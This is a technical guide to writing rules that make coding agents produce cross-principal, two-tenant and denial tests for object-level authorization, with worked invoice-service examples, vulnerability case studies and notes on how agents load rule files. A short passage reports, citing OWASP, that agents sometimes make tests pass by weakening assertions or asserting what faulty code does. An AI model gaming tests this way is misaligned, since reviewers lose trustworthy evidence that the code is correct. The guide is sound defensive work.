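# Instructing Coding Agents to Write Cross-Principal Authorization Tests

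## Missing authorization checks and the tests that expose them

A cross-principal authorization test is an automated test in which one user of an application tries to access another user's record. In a correctly written application, the attempt usually fails. Security testers made such attempts long before language models could write software. OWASP's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema (OTG-AUTHZ-002)*, a page from an older testing guide by a software security non-profit, tells testers to check every function and request for each role, and again without logging in.

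A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a code base, edit files and run commands, including tests, over many steps and often with little supervision. Agents often write application code that never checks whether the caller is allowed to access the requested record. Tests that act as only one user cannot reveal this omission, so a developer can instruct the agent to write tests with two users and tests that expect a refusal. How much this instruction changes the tests and the code is an open question.

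### Who may touch which record

A *principal* is an identity on whose behalf a program makes a request, such as a user, a service account that another program uses, or an anonymous caller. A *tenant* is a customer organization whose data the application must keep separate from other customers' data. Several users normally belong to one tenant.

Authentication establishes who the caller is, and authorization decides whether that caller may perform the requested action. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* stresses that an authenticated user often lacks permission for much of what the system can do. It gives the example of a bank whose web address for a list of transactions ends in an account number, 901. If a customer changes the number to 523 and the bank's software checks only that the customer has logged in, it returns someone else's transactions.

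*Object-level authorization* would stop this by checking whether the caller may perform the requested action on the particular record. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) expresses the underlying policy as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true when principal *u* may act on resource *r*. Security catalogues list the failure under several names, including "insecure direct object reference" and "broken object-level authorization". Both are forms of broken access control, which ranks first on OWASP's 2025 list of web application risks.

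*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) defines the requirement more exactly. It ranks a caller's authority over an object as none, read, write or full. Reading requires at least read authority, while creating, changing or deleting requires at least write authority. Every code path that leads to an access must check the caller's authority before the access takes effect. The check must use the authenticated caller's identity, cover the object that the code actually touches, require the level of authority the operation needs, and end the request on failure. A read takes effect when the data leaves the application, so code may fetch a record and then compare its owner with the caller, as long as it does so before responding.

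### An invoice service with two tenants

Suppose two companies, Acme and Birch, are tenants of a web application that stores their invoices. The Python function below is a handler, the code that answers requests to one kind of web address. It returns the invoice with a given number and has the same structure as an example in Duarte and colleagues.

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
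@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(id=invoice_id).first_or_404()
    return jsonify(id=invoice.id, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The line `@login_required` turns away anyone who has not logged in. After that, the handler looks up whatever number the caller put in the address. If invoice 1042 belongs to Acme, a Birch user who types 1042 receives it. One more condition in the query repairs the fault:

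```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
        id=invoice_id, tenant_id=current_user.tenant_id).first_or_404()
    return jsonify(id=invoice.id, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The database now returns a row only if the invoice number matches and the invoice belongs to the caller's tenant. When a Birch user requests invoice 1042, the query finds no row, so the handler returns 404 ("not found").

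A reader can't tell from the syntax of the first version that it is wrong. Duarte and colleagues observe that their faulty handler would be correct in an application where invoices were shared documents. The rule that only Acme's users may read Acme's invoices is a decision about this product, and a programmer or an agent has to know it, or infer it from the rest of the code, to recognize the missing condition as a mistake.

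Here are two tests for the handler. In both, `acme_invoice` is an invoice the test setup stored for Acme. One client sends requests as a logged-in Acme user, and the other as a logged-in Birch user.

```python
def test_acme_reads_own_invoice(acme_client, acme_invoice):
    response = acme_client.get(f"/invoices/{acme_invoice.id}")
    assert response.status_code == 200
    assert response.json["id"] == acme_invoice.id

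def test_birch_cannot_read_acme_invoice(birch_client, acme_invoice):
    response = birch_client.get(f"/invoices/{acme_invoice.id}")
    assert response.status_code == 404
```

| | Acme requests Acme's invoice | Birch requests Acme's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty handler | Status 200: test passes | Status 200: test fails |
| Corrected handler | Status 200: test passes | Status 404: test passes |

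The Acme test passes on both versions because an Acme user satisfies the added condition. The two handlers return the same response whenever permitted(*u*, *r*) is true, and both return 404 when the invoice does not exist. They differ only when the invoice exists and permitted(*u*, *r*) is false. A test suite that acts only as Acme, on a database that holds only Acme's invoices, never reaches that case, so more tests of the same kind or more careful assertions would not expose the missing check.

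The Birch test is a *cross-principal test* because one principal tries to access something that belongs to another. It is also a *two-tenant test* because the principals come from different tenants. A cross-principal test could also use two Acme employees, if the application let one keep invoices private from the other. Finally, the Birch test is a *denial test*, which passes only if the application refuses a forbidden request and the request has no effect. For a read, the test only has to check that the response is a refusal and contains none of Acme's data. If Birch tried to delete the invoice, the test would also have to check afterwards that the invoice was still in the database.

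The Acme test is still needed as the *positive control*, the matching test in which the rightful principal makes the same request and succeeds. If a programmer mistypes the web address in the handler, every request returns a 404. The Birch test then passes for a reason unrelated to authorization, and only the Acme test fails.

### Why line coverage does not reveal the fault

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests, and many teams treat a high figure as a sign of thorough testing. In the invoice service, the Acme test alone gives 100% line coverage of the handler's body, with or without the repair, because it runs both statements in each version. The repair added a condition to an existing statement, and the database evaluates that condition, so a tool that records which lines of Python ran can't show whether the condition is there. Branch coverage,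 which counts the outcomes of each `if`, can't show it either, because neither version contains an `if`.

Yang and colleagues list five common forms of the check. One is a query limited to the caller's records, as here, and another is an explicit comparison of the owner with the caller. In the second form, the handler fetches the invoice, an `if` compares its tenant with the caller's, and a separate line ends the request when they differ. The Acme test then runs three of the body's four statements, so coverage drops to 75% and shows that no test has exercised the refusal. But this helps only when someone has written the check. Without it, the faulty handler still scores 100%, higher than the correct version. A more direct measure would be to remove the check on purpose, creating what testers call an authorization mutant, and see whether any test fails.

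Reading the code to see whether it contains a check is also unreliable. Yang and colleagues found a check that restricted nothing in a popular open-source business-intelligence platform. Before deleting a personal access token, a credential that scripts use to log in, the code called a permission library to check whether the caller was allowed to delete it. But the code gave the library the caller's own user identifier instead of the identifier of the token's stored owner, so the library approved every caller. When the researchers asked a language model whether the code restricted the deletion, the model cited this call. An attacker with the lowest default role could delete another user's token with a single request, even across tenants, and receive status 200. A denial test with two users would have failed on this code, because its result depends on the response and on whether the token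 survives.

### The Lovable row-level-security case

Lovable is a platform that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, a competitor, was examining Linkable, a site made with Lovable. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how he altered one of the queries that the page sent from his browser and received the site's whole table of users, including the email addresses of about 500 people. The CVE number identifies the case in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

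The applications kept their authorization rules in an unusual place, the database. In the technical disclosure, *CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) explains that the browser queried the database directly, with a key that was public by design, and that the applications relied on row-level security alone to keep data private. Row-level security is a PostgreSQL feature that lets a developer attach a policy to a table, so that each request returns only the rows the policy allows. A sound policy for private data compares the logged-in user with the owner recorded in the row, much as the corrected invoice handler compares tenants. If nobody has enabled row-level security on an exposed table, a caller can retrieve every row.

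To see how common this was, Palmer and a colleague wrote a script that visited the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It captured the requests each page sent to outside services and changed them into requests for all the data. The script found 303 endpoints with inadequate settings in 170 projects, or 10.3% of those it visited. It didn't log in or go beyond the homepages, so it probably missed other exposed data on these sites. The showcase is also not a random sample of Lovable projects, so the percentage can't be assumed to hold for all of them.

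When Palmer went back to Linkable in May, the policies seemed to work for logged-in users. But when he deleted the authorization header, the part of the request that identified him, the restrictions disappeared. As an anonymous caller, he could read the data and insert a record with its payment status set to "paid" without going through the payment service. A test in which one logged-in customer requested another's record might well have passed on this site, so a test suite built around Acme and Birch users also needs a caller with no login.

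According to Palmer, the security scanner Lovable had released in April checked whether a table had a policy, but not whether the policy was correct. A policy whose condition is `true` would pass such a scan and let every caller read every row. Palmer's advice includes sending forbidden requests to the application, both without logging in and as one user requesting another user's private data, which is a manual cross-principal test.

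NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, labels the vulnerability "Disputed". The supplier says that each Lovable customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. This argument concerns who should have written the policies and does not refute Palmer's observations of the exposed tables. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the corresponding entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, or "critical".

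The reason the policies were missing is less certain. Palmer suspected that many users did not understand the database's security settings and that Lovable connected their applications without configuring them properly. His script probed live sites but did not collect users' prompts or look for test suites, so the case cannot show whether an instruction to write cross-principal tests would have prevented the exposure.

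### Why an agent leaves the check out

Requests for new functionality rarely include the authorization rule. A developer who wants an invoice page might write "add an endpoint that returns an invoice by its number". A handler that does this without checking who owns the invoice still shows the right amount when the developer logs in and opens one. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports broken access control in 64% of 200 deployed applications that agents had written almost entirely, and traces over half of all the vulnerabilities found to security requirements that users had not made explicit in their requests.

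The tests do not make up for this. An agent typically runs the existing suite after a change and repairs whatever fails. If every test acts as Acme, the faulty handler causes no failures. When the agent adds a test, the shortest way to demonstrate the new feature is to create one user and one invoice and check that the user can read the invoice. An agent that didn't consider Birch while writing the handler has little reason to do so while writing the test, because it bases both on the same reading of the request.

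A missing check is also hard to identify from the code, because the condition absent from one handler may exist elsewhere, for instance in a shared layer that adds the tenant to every query. Duarte and colleagues point out that saying a check is missing is a claim about the whole application, and the applications in their benchmark had a median of 220 routes, the address patterns that a web application answers. They gave an agent the source code of applications with 30 published access-control vulnerabilities. Left to search in its own way, the agent found 3. The same model found 19 with a procedure that took it through the application one route at a time and had it infer what each route should guarantee. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used programs that scan source code for known patterns of error, found none. These figures do not measure how often agents omit a check when writing new code,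 but they suggest that a model can often work out the missing rule when directed to each route, which is some reason to expect an explicit instruction to help.

### Where the instruction can go

Developers can put such an instruction in three main places. A *rule file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains standing instructions in the project's repository, and a coding agent loads it when it works there. A *task specification* describes one piece of work to the agent, including the developer's criteria for accepting it. The *system prompt* is text that the agent's maker or operator puts before the user's messages, and it applies to every task the agent performs under that configuration.

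For the invoice service, the instruction might require two tests for every endpoint that takes a record number, one in which the owning tenant succeeds and one in which the other tenant is refused. Its value depends on several steps, any of which may fail. The instruction must reach the model and still be in its context when it writes the tests. The agent must follow it rather than write the feature and stop at the Acme test. If the agent does write a Birch test, that test must fail when the query lacks the tenant condition. Finally, the handler must stop returning Acme's invoice to Birch. No controlled trial appears to have tested this exact instruction through all of these steps, and most of the available evidence comes from studies of one step at a time.

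## What a rule requiring two-tenant and denial tests has to say

Suppose a developer adds the line "Write security tests for every new endpoint" to the invoice service's rule file. The agent builds the faulty invoice handler and adds a test in which a caller with no login requests invoice 1042 and receives status 401 ("log in first"). The test passes because `@login_required` rejects the caller. The agent has followed the rule, since this is a security test, but Birch can still read Acme's invoices.

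A rule is checkable if a reviewer can tell from the rule and the agent's changes alone whether the agent followed it. To become checkable, the line above must specify when it applies, which users the tests log in as, which operations they attempt, what a refusal looks like, what must still be true after a refused write, and which requests must succeed.

### When the rule applies and who the callers are

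The rule should apply to any change to a route, background job or query that takes a record's identifier or returns customers' records. This trigger is safer than "security-relevant changes", because an agent that forgot the tenant condition probably did not think of the invoice page as a security matter. The request "add an endpoint that returns an invoice by its number" fits the description, and the agent does not have to judge the risk first. The trigger also covers harmless cases, such as a public price list, so the project needs a place to record that some data is public.

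The rule then has to name the callers the test setup, or fixtures, must create. "Two users" is too loose, because both could work for Acme. The invoice service needs four callers: the Acme user who created the invoice, a colleague at Acme, a Birch user, and an anonymous caller. The anonymous caller is needed to catch faults like the one at Linkable.

The Acme and Birch users should have the same role. If the Birch user were a trainee and the Acme user a manager, a role check could refuse the trainee and hide a missing tenant check. Tessl's *cross-tenant-data-leak-tests*, a published skill, also requires the two users to have the same role. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the file's description. This one also requires the tests to connect with the database role that the live application uses, because a PostgreSQL superuser bypasses row-level security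 and tests run as a superuser would not show whether the policies work.

### Sixteen cells for one invoice

The callers and operations form a grid, usually called an access matrix, which gives permitted(*u*, *r*) for each operation. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compare this intended policy with what the code does. A vulnerability is a request that the policy denies and the code allows. They also define the opposite error, an over-restriction, which locks out someone who should have access. A test can detect either error only where somebody has stated the policy, and Liu and colleagues observe that web applications rarely have a documented policy.

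For the invoice service, four callers and four operations give 16 cells. Assume that each invoice records which Acme user created it, and call that user the owner.

| Caller | Read | List | Update | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, at Acme | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed* |
| Colleague, at Acme | Allowed* | Allowed* | Allowed* | Denied* |
| Birch user | Denied | Denied | Denied | Denied |
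| Anonymous caller | Denied | Denied | Denied | Denied |

An asterisk marks a cell that depends on a further policy decision, and the entry shows one reasonable choice. Someone has to write down the rule "an invoice is private to the tenant that issued it", from which all eight cells in the bottom two rows follow.

The colleague's row depends on whether an invoice belongs to the company or to the employee who wrote it, and the code is consistent with either answer. One agent might see that the corrected handler compares only tenants and conclude that colleagues may do anything with each other's invoices. Another might see that the invoices table has a column for the creator and conclude that colleagues may not even read them. The owner's right to delete is also uncertain, because a company may want to keep every invoice it has sent. Even an "allowed" cell can leave a decision open, since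 an owner who may correct the amount should perhaps not be able to mark the invoice as paid.

In the list column, "denied" means that a Birch user's request for invoices should succeed and return Birch's invoices but none of Acme's. If Birch has no invoices, a broken endpoint that always returns an empty list passes the test. HelpMeTest's *Multi-Tenant SaaS Testing*, a guide with sample tests, avoids this in a database example by checking that the tenant's own project is present and the other tenant's project is absent.

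Creating an invoice has no column because no record exists yet for anyone to own, but it still needs a test. A Birch user could send Acme's tenant identifier in the request body, and a handler that doesn't check the identifier would file the new invoice under Acme. Tessl includes a test for this.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the policy is the part models most often get wrong. The team collected 46 published access-control vulnerabilities from six open-source web applications, gave each model a description of the vulnerability and the steps for exploiting it, and asked for a patch. Two coding agents that could explore the whole repository, Claude Code and Codex, repaired 79% and 77% of the vulnerabilities on average over three runs. Eight models that had to answer in one turn, with only the files that the official patch had changed, averaged 38%. About three-eighths of those single-turn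 patches failed before any test ran, mostly because the model had garbled the patch format. When the models could correct such errors and request more files, the average rose to 66%.

The team then looked at the 2,735 patches, from all of these conditions, that applied cleanly and compiled where necessary. The rule about who may do what was wholly or partly wrong in 23% of them, while only 6% put the check in the wrong place. A language model assigned these labels. On a sample of failing patches, it agreed with the majority of three security PhD students 93% of the time about the rule and 98% about the place. The models that wrote the patches already had information on which request to refuse. An agent building a new endpoint may lack even that, so a written matrix ought to help it at least as much, though the study did not test one.

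The same study shows why a read test cannot replace tests for the other columns. In Apache InLong, a tool for moving data between systems, a missing check let users delete, stop and restart data sources that belonged to others. The maintainers patched those three paths in April 2023, but the same fault remained in a sibling function, `forceDelete`, until June 2026. Liu and colleagues noticed it because several models had protected that function in their patches without being told to look there. A rule that lists only "read, list, update and delete" could miss such a function too. The rule should cover every route that reaches the record, including exports and bulk actions.

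### What a refusal looks like

The Birch test expects 404, though many projects would have chosen 403 ("forbidden"). Tessl recommends 404 because 403 confirms that a record with that identifier exists, so a Birch user who tried one number after another would learn which ones other companies were using. Tessl acknowledges that 404 makes debugging slightly harder, because a developer who reads it in a log cannot tell a refusal from a wrong address. The tests of moleculesai.app, which hosts a project with several tenants, also check that the text of the 404 response contains none of the words "tenant", "org", "forbidden" and "denied".

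Concealment matters less inside a company. An Acme colleague who may read invoice 1042 but not delete it already knows it exists, so a 404 would only confuse them. The sample rule below therefore uses 403 for colleagues, 404 for other tenants and 401 for anonymous callers. A site with a login page might redirect anonymous callers to it instead.

Some guides accept either 403 or 404; HelpMeTest, for example, requires "403/404, not 200". Such a test is easy to reuse across projects, but it also passes on an application that returns 403 for Acme's invoices and 404 for unused invoice numbers, which lets an outsider find out which invoices exist. A stricter test also requests an unused invoice number and requires the two responses to match.

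### What must be true after a refused write

A status code is weak evidence of whether a write happened. A handler might save the new amount before checking the tenant, then return 404 even though the record has changed. Liu and colleagues note that unauthorized writes usually leave no trace in the response. Their test programs therefore submit a unique marker as the attacker, look for it in the victim's database row, and then read the record again as the victim.

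For an agent's rule, reading the record again as its owner is the easier half to require, because the test doesn't need to know how the database is arranged:

```python
def test_birch_cannot_update_acme_invoice(
        acme_client, birch_client, acme_invoice):
    url = f"/invoices/{acme_invoice.id}"
    before = acme_client.get(url).json["amount"]

    response = birch_client.patch(url, json={"amount": before + 1})

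    assert response.status_code == 404
    assert acme_client.get(url).json["amount"] == before
```

The test assumes that amounts are whole numbers. It would miss a change to a field that the application doesn't return, such as an internal approval flag. To check those fields, the test has to query the database directly.

Liu and colleagues use a similar marker for reads. They put a long random string in the victim's record, then search the attacker's response for it. The invoice fixture could include such a string in a notes field, provided the handler normally returns the notes. The same check would then work for a web page, a spreadsheet export or a PDF from which the test can extract text.

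### Why the rule must also require successes

OpenEMR is an open-source medical records system. Until March 2023, any logged-in user, including a receptionist, could view, create and change prescriptions for any patient (CVE-2023-2946). The official patch added a call to OpenEMR's central permission function before the prescription module opened, which was the right place for the check. But the patch passed the label `prescriptions`, while the permission was configured as `rx`. The function found no matching permission and returned false for physicians as well as receptionists.

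A denial test with a receptionist would have passed on this patch, but a positive control in which a physician opened a prescription would have failed at once. Instead, a user found the bug in May, almost two months after the patch, and reported it under the title "Physician Can't Fill Up Prescriptions". OpenEMR released a fix the next day.

Another OpenEMR patch locked out the rightful owner of a record. CVE-2022-4505 let a patient open another patient's appointment by changing a number in the request. The patch searched the patient's own appointments for the requested one, using a PHP function that returns the position of the match. Positions start at 0, and PHP treats 0 as false, so for nearly two years the code refused patients access to the first appointment in their own list. A patient with only one appointment has it at position 0, so even the simplest positive control, with one patient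 and one appointment, should have exposed the mistake.

Liu and colleagues could catch such errors because they had two test programs for each vulnerability, one that attempts the exploit and one that checks that a legitimate user can still do what the patch should not affect. Security experts prepared both with help from language models and confirmed that, on the unpatched application, the exploit worked and the legitimate request succeeded. Five of the 46 official patches failed at least one test.

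The models' patches show that neither test makes the other redundant. Of the 2,735 that reached this stage, 1,925 passed both tests, 169 blocked the exploit but broke legitimate use, 588 preserved legitimate use but left the exploit open, and 53 failed both. A project with only the denial test would have accepted 2,094 patches, 8% of which would have locked out a legitimate user. A project with only the positive control would have accepted 2,513, of which 23% were still exploitable. The models had instructions to stop a known attack, so the proportions could be quite different for new features.

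The access matrix already supplies the positive controls. Each column contains at least one allowed cell, and the test for that cell is the control for the denials below it. If nobody at a company may delete an invoice, the delete column has no allowed cell, and it is better to remove the endpoint.

### The rule written out

With these decisions made, the developer can replace the original line with a standing rule for the repository. The rule's text assumes that the matrix is in its own file, which can also list which kinds of record are public.

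```markdown
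## Authorization tests

This rule applies when you add or change a route, background job or
query that takes a record identifier or returns customers' records.

1. Find the record type in docs/access-matrix.md. If a cell is missing,
   treat it as denied and list it in your summary under "Policy needed".
   Do not work out the policy from existing code.
2. Use the fixtures owner_client, colleague_client, birch_client and
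   anonymous_client. The three logged-in users have the same role. Acme
   and Birch each have at least one record of the type under test.
   Connect to the database with the role that production uses.
3. Test every cell on every route that reaches the record, including
   exports, bulk actions and "force" variants.
4. Expect 404 for a user of another tenant, with the same body as for an
   identifier that does not exist. Expect 403 for a colleague without
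   permission and 401 for a caller without a login.
5. After a refused update or delete, read the record as its owner and
   assert that nothing has changed.
6. For each refused request, test the same request from a caller whom
   the matrix allows. Assert that it succeeds and has its effect.
7. In list tests, assert that the caller's own record is present and the
   other tenant's record is absent.
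8. When testing creation, send the other tenant's identifier in the body
   and assert that no record appears in that tenant.
9. If one of these tests fails, correct the application. Do not change
   the matrix or the expected result to make the test pass.
```

A reviewer can check almost every item against the agent's changes. For example, the reviewer can check item 3 by listing the routes that reach an invoice and looking for the tests of each. Item 1 is the exception, because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent read the policy or guessed it correctly. Item 1's default of "denied" will sometimes lock out a legitimate colleague, as the OpenEMR patches did, but that colleague can complain, whereas Acme would have no obvious sign that Birch was reading its invoices.

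In a task specification, the developer can put the decisions into the text and leave out the lookup. The following criteria cover the four cells of the delete column:

```markdown
Task: add DELETE /invoices/<id>.

Acceptance criteria, for an invoice that an Acme user created. Write a
separate test for each caller.

- The owner receives 204, and a later read returns 404.
- An Acme colleague receives 403, and the owner can still read the
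  invoice.
- A Birch user receives 404, with the same body as for an invoice number
  that does not exist, and the owner can still read the invoice.
- A caller without a login receives 401, and the owner can still read
  the invoice.

All existing tests pass without edits.
```

This version is shorter and leaves less to interpretation, but it applies only to this task. If the next task is a spreadsheet export and its author forgets to include the criteria, only the standing rule requires the tests.

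OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises developers to write authorization tests by hand, and not to let one agent write both security-critical code and its tests without independent verification. It warns that agents sometimes get a test suite to pass by weakening assertions or by asserting whatever the faulty code does. The matrix addresses part of this concern, because a person decides the 16 results and the agent only translates them into code. Item 9 is meant to address the rest, but it relies on the same agent to follow it. A cautious team would require a person to review the tests and to approve any change to the matrix, as OWASP recommends for rule files.

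### Published skills for tenant isolation

Practitioners have published such instructions for agents, and two examples show which elements are easy to leave out. One is a skill in the Tessl registry, which lists the repository testland/qa as the skill's source. The other is *Multi-Tenant Isolation Testing Skill*, the Glama directory's copy of a skill written for a Rust server called Pierre.

| Element | Tessl | Glama |
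|---|---|---|
| When it applies | New features, new places that hold tenant data, and investigations of leaks | Changes to authorization, schema or tenant code; before deployment; weekly |
| Callers | Users of two tenants with equal privileges; no anonymous caller | Two tenants; no anonymous caller |
| Operations on records | Read, list and create; no refused update or delete | Mainly reads; no refused update or delete |
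| Expected refusal | Usually 404, with the reason | 403, an empty result or "not found", depending on the scenario |
| Unchanged state after a refused write | Absent | Absent |
| Positive control | Absent from the tests of the application's endpoints | Mentioned, but no scenario specifies one |

Tessl comes closer to a checkable rule. It has the agent list every place that holds tenant data, pair each place with kinds of attack, and write at least one test for each relevant pair, so a reviewer can look for pairs without tests. It also covers places that the invoice matrix omits, including file storage, search indexes, caches and background jobs. One of its tests makes two tenants share one database connection, to catch a server that answers the second tenant's request with the first tenant's settings still in force. A suite that opens a new connection for every test would miss that fault.

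The test suite's gaps are in the ordinary endpoints. An application that returned 404 for every document would pass the main read test. The test for a forged tenant identifier inspects the new record only if the server returns 201 ("created"), so it also passes when creation is broken for everyone. No test has one tenant try to change or delete the other's document, although such a request could do the most damage.

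The skill on Glama is mostly a guide to running tests that Pierre already has. Its manual procedure creates two tenants but leaves the cross-tenant attempt as a comment for someone to fill in. A search for database queries that don't mention `tenant_id` could find a handler like the faulty one in the invoice service, but it would also flag correct queries on tables that have no tenants. The skill's list of when to run it also has a gap, because a developer who adds an invoice page without writing any authorization code may not see this as a change to "authorization" or "tenant-related code", and so may never run the skill.

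Neither page reports an experiment in which agents wrote tests with and without the skill. Tessl's registry shows a quality score of 92% for its entry under "Does it follow best practices?", but the score is for the skill's text, not for tests that an agent wrote with it.

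## How rule files, task specifications and system prompts reach the agent

Suppose the developer commits the nine-item rule to the invoice service's repository and then asks an agent to "add an endpoint that returns an invoice by its number". The rule can influence the agent only if its text is in the model's context, which is the input the model uses to produce its next reply. The agent's software assembles that context. Depending on where the developer put the rule, the software may insert it at the start, partway through the work, or not at all.

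### What the model receives

An agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model a request, and the model replies with text or asks for a tool. The software runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the next request. For the invoice endpoint, the context grows in roughly this order:

1. The system prompt and the descriptions of the available tools, which come mostly from the agent's maker.
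2. The rule file, which the software inserts as a message.
3. The task specification, or whatever else the developer typed.
4. Source files, each of which arrives as tool output when the model asks to open it.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) lists the tools of Ark, a research prototype. The model can list a directory, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish by returning its changes. An agent like this could add the invoice handler after reading only one file, without seeing that the test setup already contains a Birch user.

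The developer's own words are a small part of the context. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In the request from version 2.1.243 of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, tool descriptions took up 57,346 of 74,078 characters and the system prompt another 9,517. The team used a 21-character test prompt and ran each agent in an empty directory with no rule file, so a real request contains more from the developer. Even so, the previous section's acceptance criteria for deleting an invoice are just over 500 characters long, less than 1% of the length of that request.

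Paixão and colleagues point out that length does not measure influence, but the makers' instructions also differ a good deal in content. Excluding tool descriptions, guidance on how to analyze, change and verify code made up 22% of the instruction text in the latest release of OpenCode and 1% in that of Claude Code. The same rule file is therefore combined with rather different advice in each agent.

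### How Claude Code and Codex insert the rule file

Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message, the type that normally contains what the user typed, directly after the system prompt. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, quote the preamble that Claude Code adds, which tells the model that the file's instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that it must follow them exactly. OpenAI's Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md in a user message. It adds a heading with the project's path and encloses the text in a tag named INSTRUCTIONS, but has no such preamble.

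Anthropic's documentation confirms the file's position but does not quote the preamble. It describes the file as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may not comply, especially if the instructions are vague or conflict.

Source code reaches the model as tool output, and this difference may matter. Xu and Wu explain that developers train models to follow system and user messages ahead of tool output, so that a sentence hidden in a web page or a file cannot redirect the agent. The access matrix also arrives as tool output, because the sample rule gives only its path, `docs/access-matrix.md`, and the model has to open the file. The model may therefore give the policy less priority than the rule. In Claude Code, the developer can write `@docs/access-matrix.md` in CLAUDE.md, without the backticks, and the software then loads the matrix together with the rule. The matrix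 takes up space in every session, but 16 cells need little, and the developer no longer depends on the agent to open the file.

When several rule files apply, both agents put the more specific ones later. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex joins the files from the repository's root down to the current directory, and later guidance overrides earlier guidance. Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default, so a very long root file can keep more specific ones from being included. Anthropic doesn't promise that later text overrides earlier text, and if two files contradict each other, Claude may follow either.

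If a project's developers use several agents, they may prefer to share one AGENTS.md. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced support for that file alongside CLAUDE.md and Copilot's own formats. Claude Code has read AGENTS.md directly since version 2.1.277, but by default only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. CLAUDE.local.md holds one developer's private notes. If an Acme-service developer creates one to record a preferred test database, Claude Code stops reading the shared AGENTS.md on that machine, and that developer's sessions no longer include the authorization rule. A CLAUDE.md that imports AGENTS.md prevents this. `/context all` lists the files that loaded at launch.

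### Where the invoice rule loads and where the agent misses it

Developers can also attach instructions to part of a repository. A nested rule file sits in a subdirectory and applies to the code there. A path-scoped rule lists file patterns in its header, and the software loads the rule when the agent works with a matching file. Skills, such as the one from Tessl, also load on demand. These arrangements save context, but each makes loading depend on a condition that the invoice task may not meet.

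| Where the developer puts the rule | When Claude Code loads it | How the agent can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the root directory | At the start of the session | The developer's settings exclude the file |
| CLAUDE.md in `app/invoices/` | When the agent reads or edits another file in that directory | It adds an invoice export in `app/reports/` and opens nothing in `app/invoices/` |
| Path-scoped rule for `tests/**` | When the agent reads or edits a matching file | It edits the handler and opens no test file |
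| Skill | When the developer invokes it or the model judges it relevant | The model treats the invoice page as ordinary feature work |

*Teaching the Agent Our Craft* (Haldeman, 2026) describes how a small team working on a multi-tenant health platform attached its frontend testing rules to files using patterns that matched only test files. This works well for conventions the agent needs only while editing tests, such as how a test should find a button on a page.

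The invoice rule has to prompt the agent to write a test. If the developer attaches it to `tests/**`, an agent can open the handler's file, add the endpoint, run the existing suite and finish without ever loading the rule. Running the suite executes the test files, but Anthropic doesn't list that among the actions that load a path-scoped rule. Creating a new test file does load it, but by then the agent has already written the first draft and would have to go back and add the Birch test.

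Adding the application's code to the patterns closes most of this gap:

```markdown
---
paths:
  - "app/**/*.py"
  - "tests/**/*.py"
---
```

The agent almost always has to read existing code before it adds an endpoint, so the rule would usually load before the agent writes anything. The patterns would still not cover a background job in a separate `workers/` directory. The root file is safer for a rule that must apply wherever code touches customers' records. However, putting the rule there makes that file longer, and Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file and warns that longer files reduce adherence.

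Codex handles nested files differently. *Advanced AGENTS.md Patterns for Monorepos* (2026), a practitioner's guide, explains that Codex builds its chain of instructions once, at the start of the session, from the repository's root down to the directory where the developer launched it. If the developer launches Codex in the root directory, the chain includes the root file but not `app/invoices/AGENTS.md`. The model may still open that file while working, but its contents then arrive as tool output.

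The model at first sees only a skill's name and short description. As a skill, the invoice rule would need a description such as "use when adding or changing any endpoint that returns customers' records", because a description that mentions only "authorization testing" has the same weakness as a rule for "security-relevant changes".

Cross-principal tests can also be missed when an agent delegates test writing. In Haldeman's project, the main agent passes each test to a subagent, a separate model session with an empty context, and gives it only a description of the expected behavior. The team wanted the tests to reflect the requirements, not the code. In Haldeman's example, an endpoint that returns a playlist by its identifier must respond with status 200 and the playlist's data. A similar description for the invoice endpoint would produce the Acme test. The Birch test would need its own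 description, so the main agent must have the rule in its context while it plans the tests.

### Choosing between the three channels

| | System prompt | Rule file | Task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Applies to every task under one configuration, until the maker or operator changes it | Applies to every session that loads it | Applies to one conversation |
| Specificity | Has to suit many projects, unless an operator writes it for one | Can name the project's fixtures and matrix | Can give the expected status for one endpoint |
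| Who can change it | The agent's maker or operator | Anyone who can commit to the repository | Whoever writes the task |

Makers of coding agents often revise their own instructions. Paixão and colleagues found that 29% of updates from one release to the next changed the instruction text or tools, and Claude Code's policy on code comments changed five times. A developer can add text to Claude Code's system prompt with `--append-system-prompt`, but has to pass it at launch, which suits an automated job better than a team that starts sessions by hand.

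An agent can also lose instructions during a long session. When a conversation grows too large, Claude Code compacts it into a summary, and instructions that the developer gave only in conversation can disappear. Claude Code then rereads the root CLAUDE.md from disk, but it reloads nested files and path-scoped rules only when the agent next accesses a matching file. If the delete criteria matter, the developer can save them in a file and have the agent reopen it before finishing.

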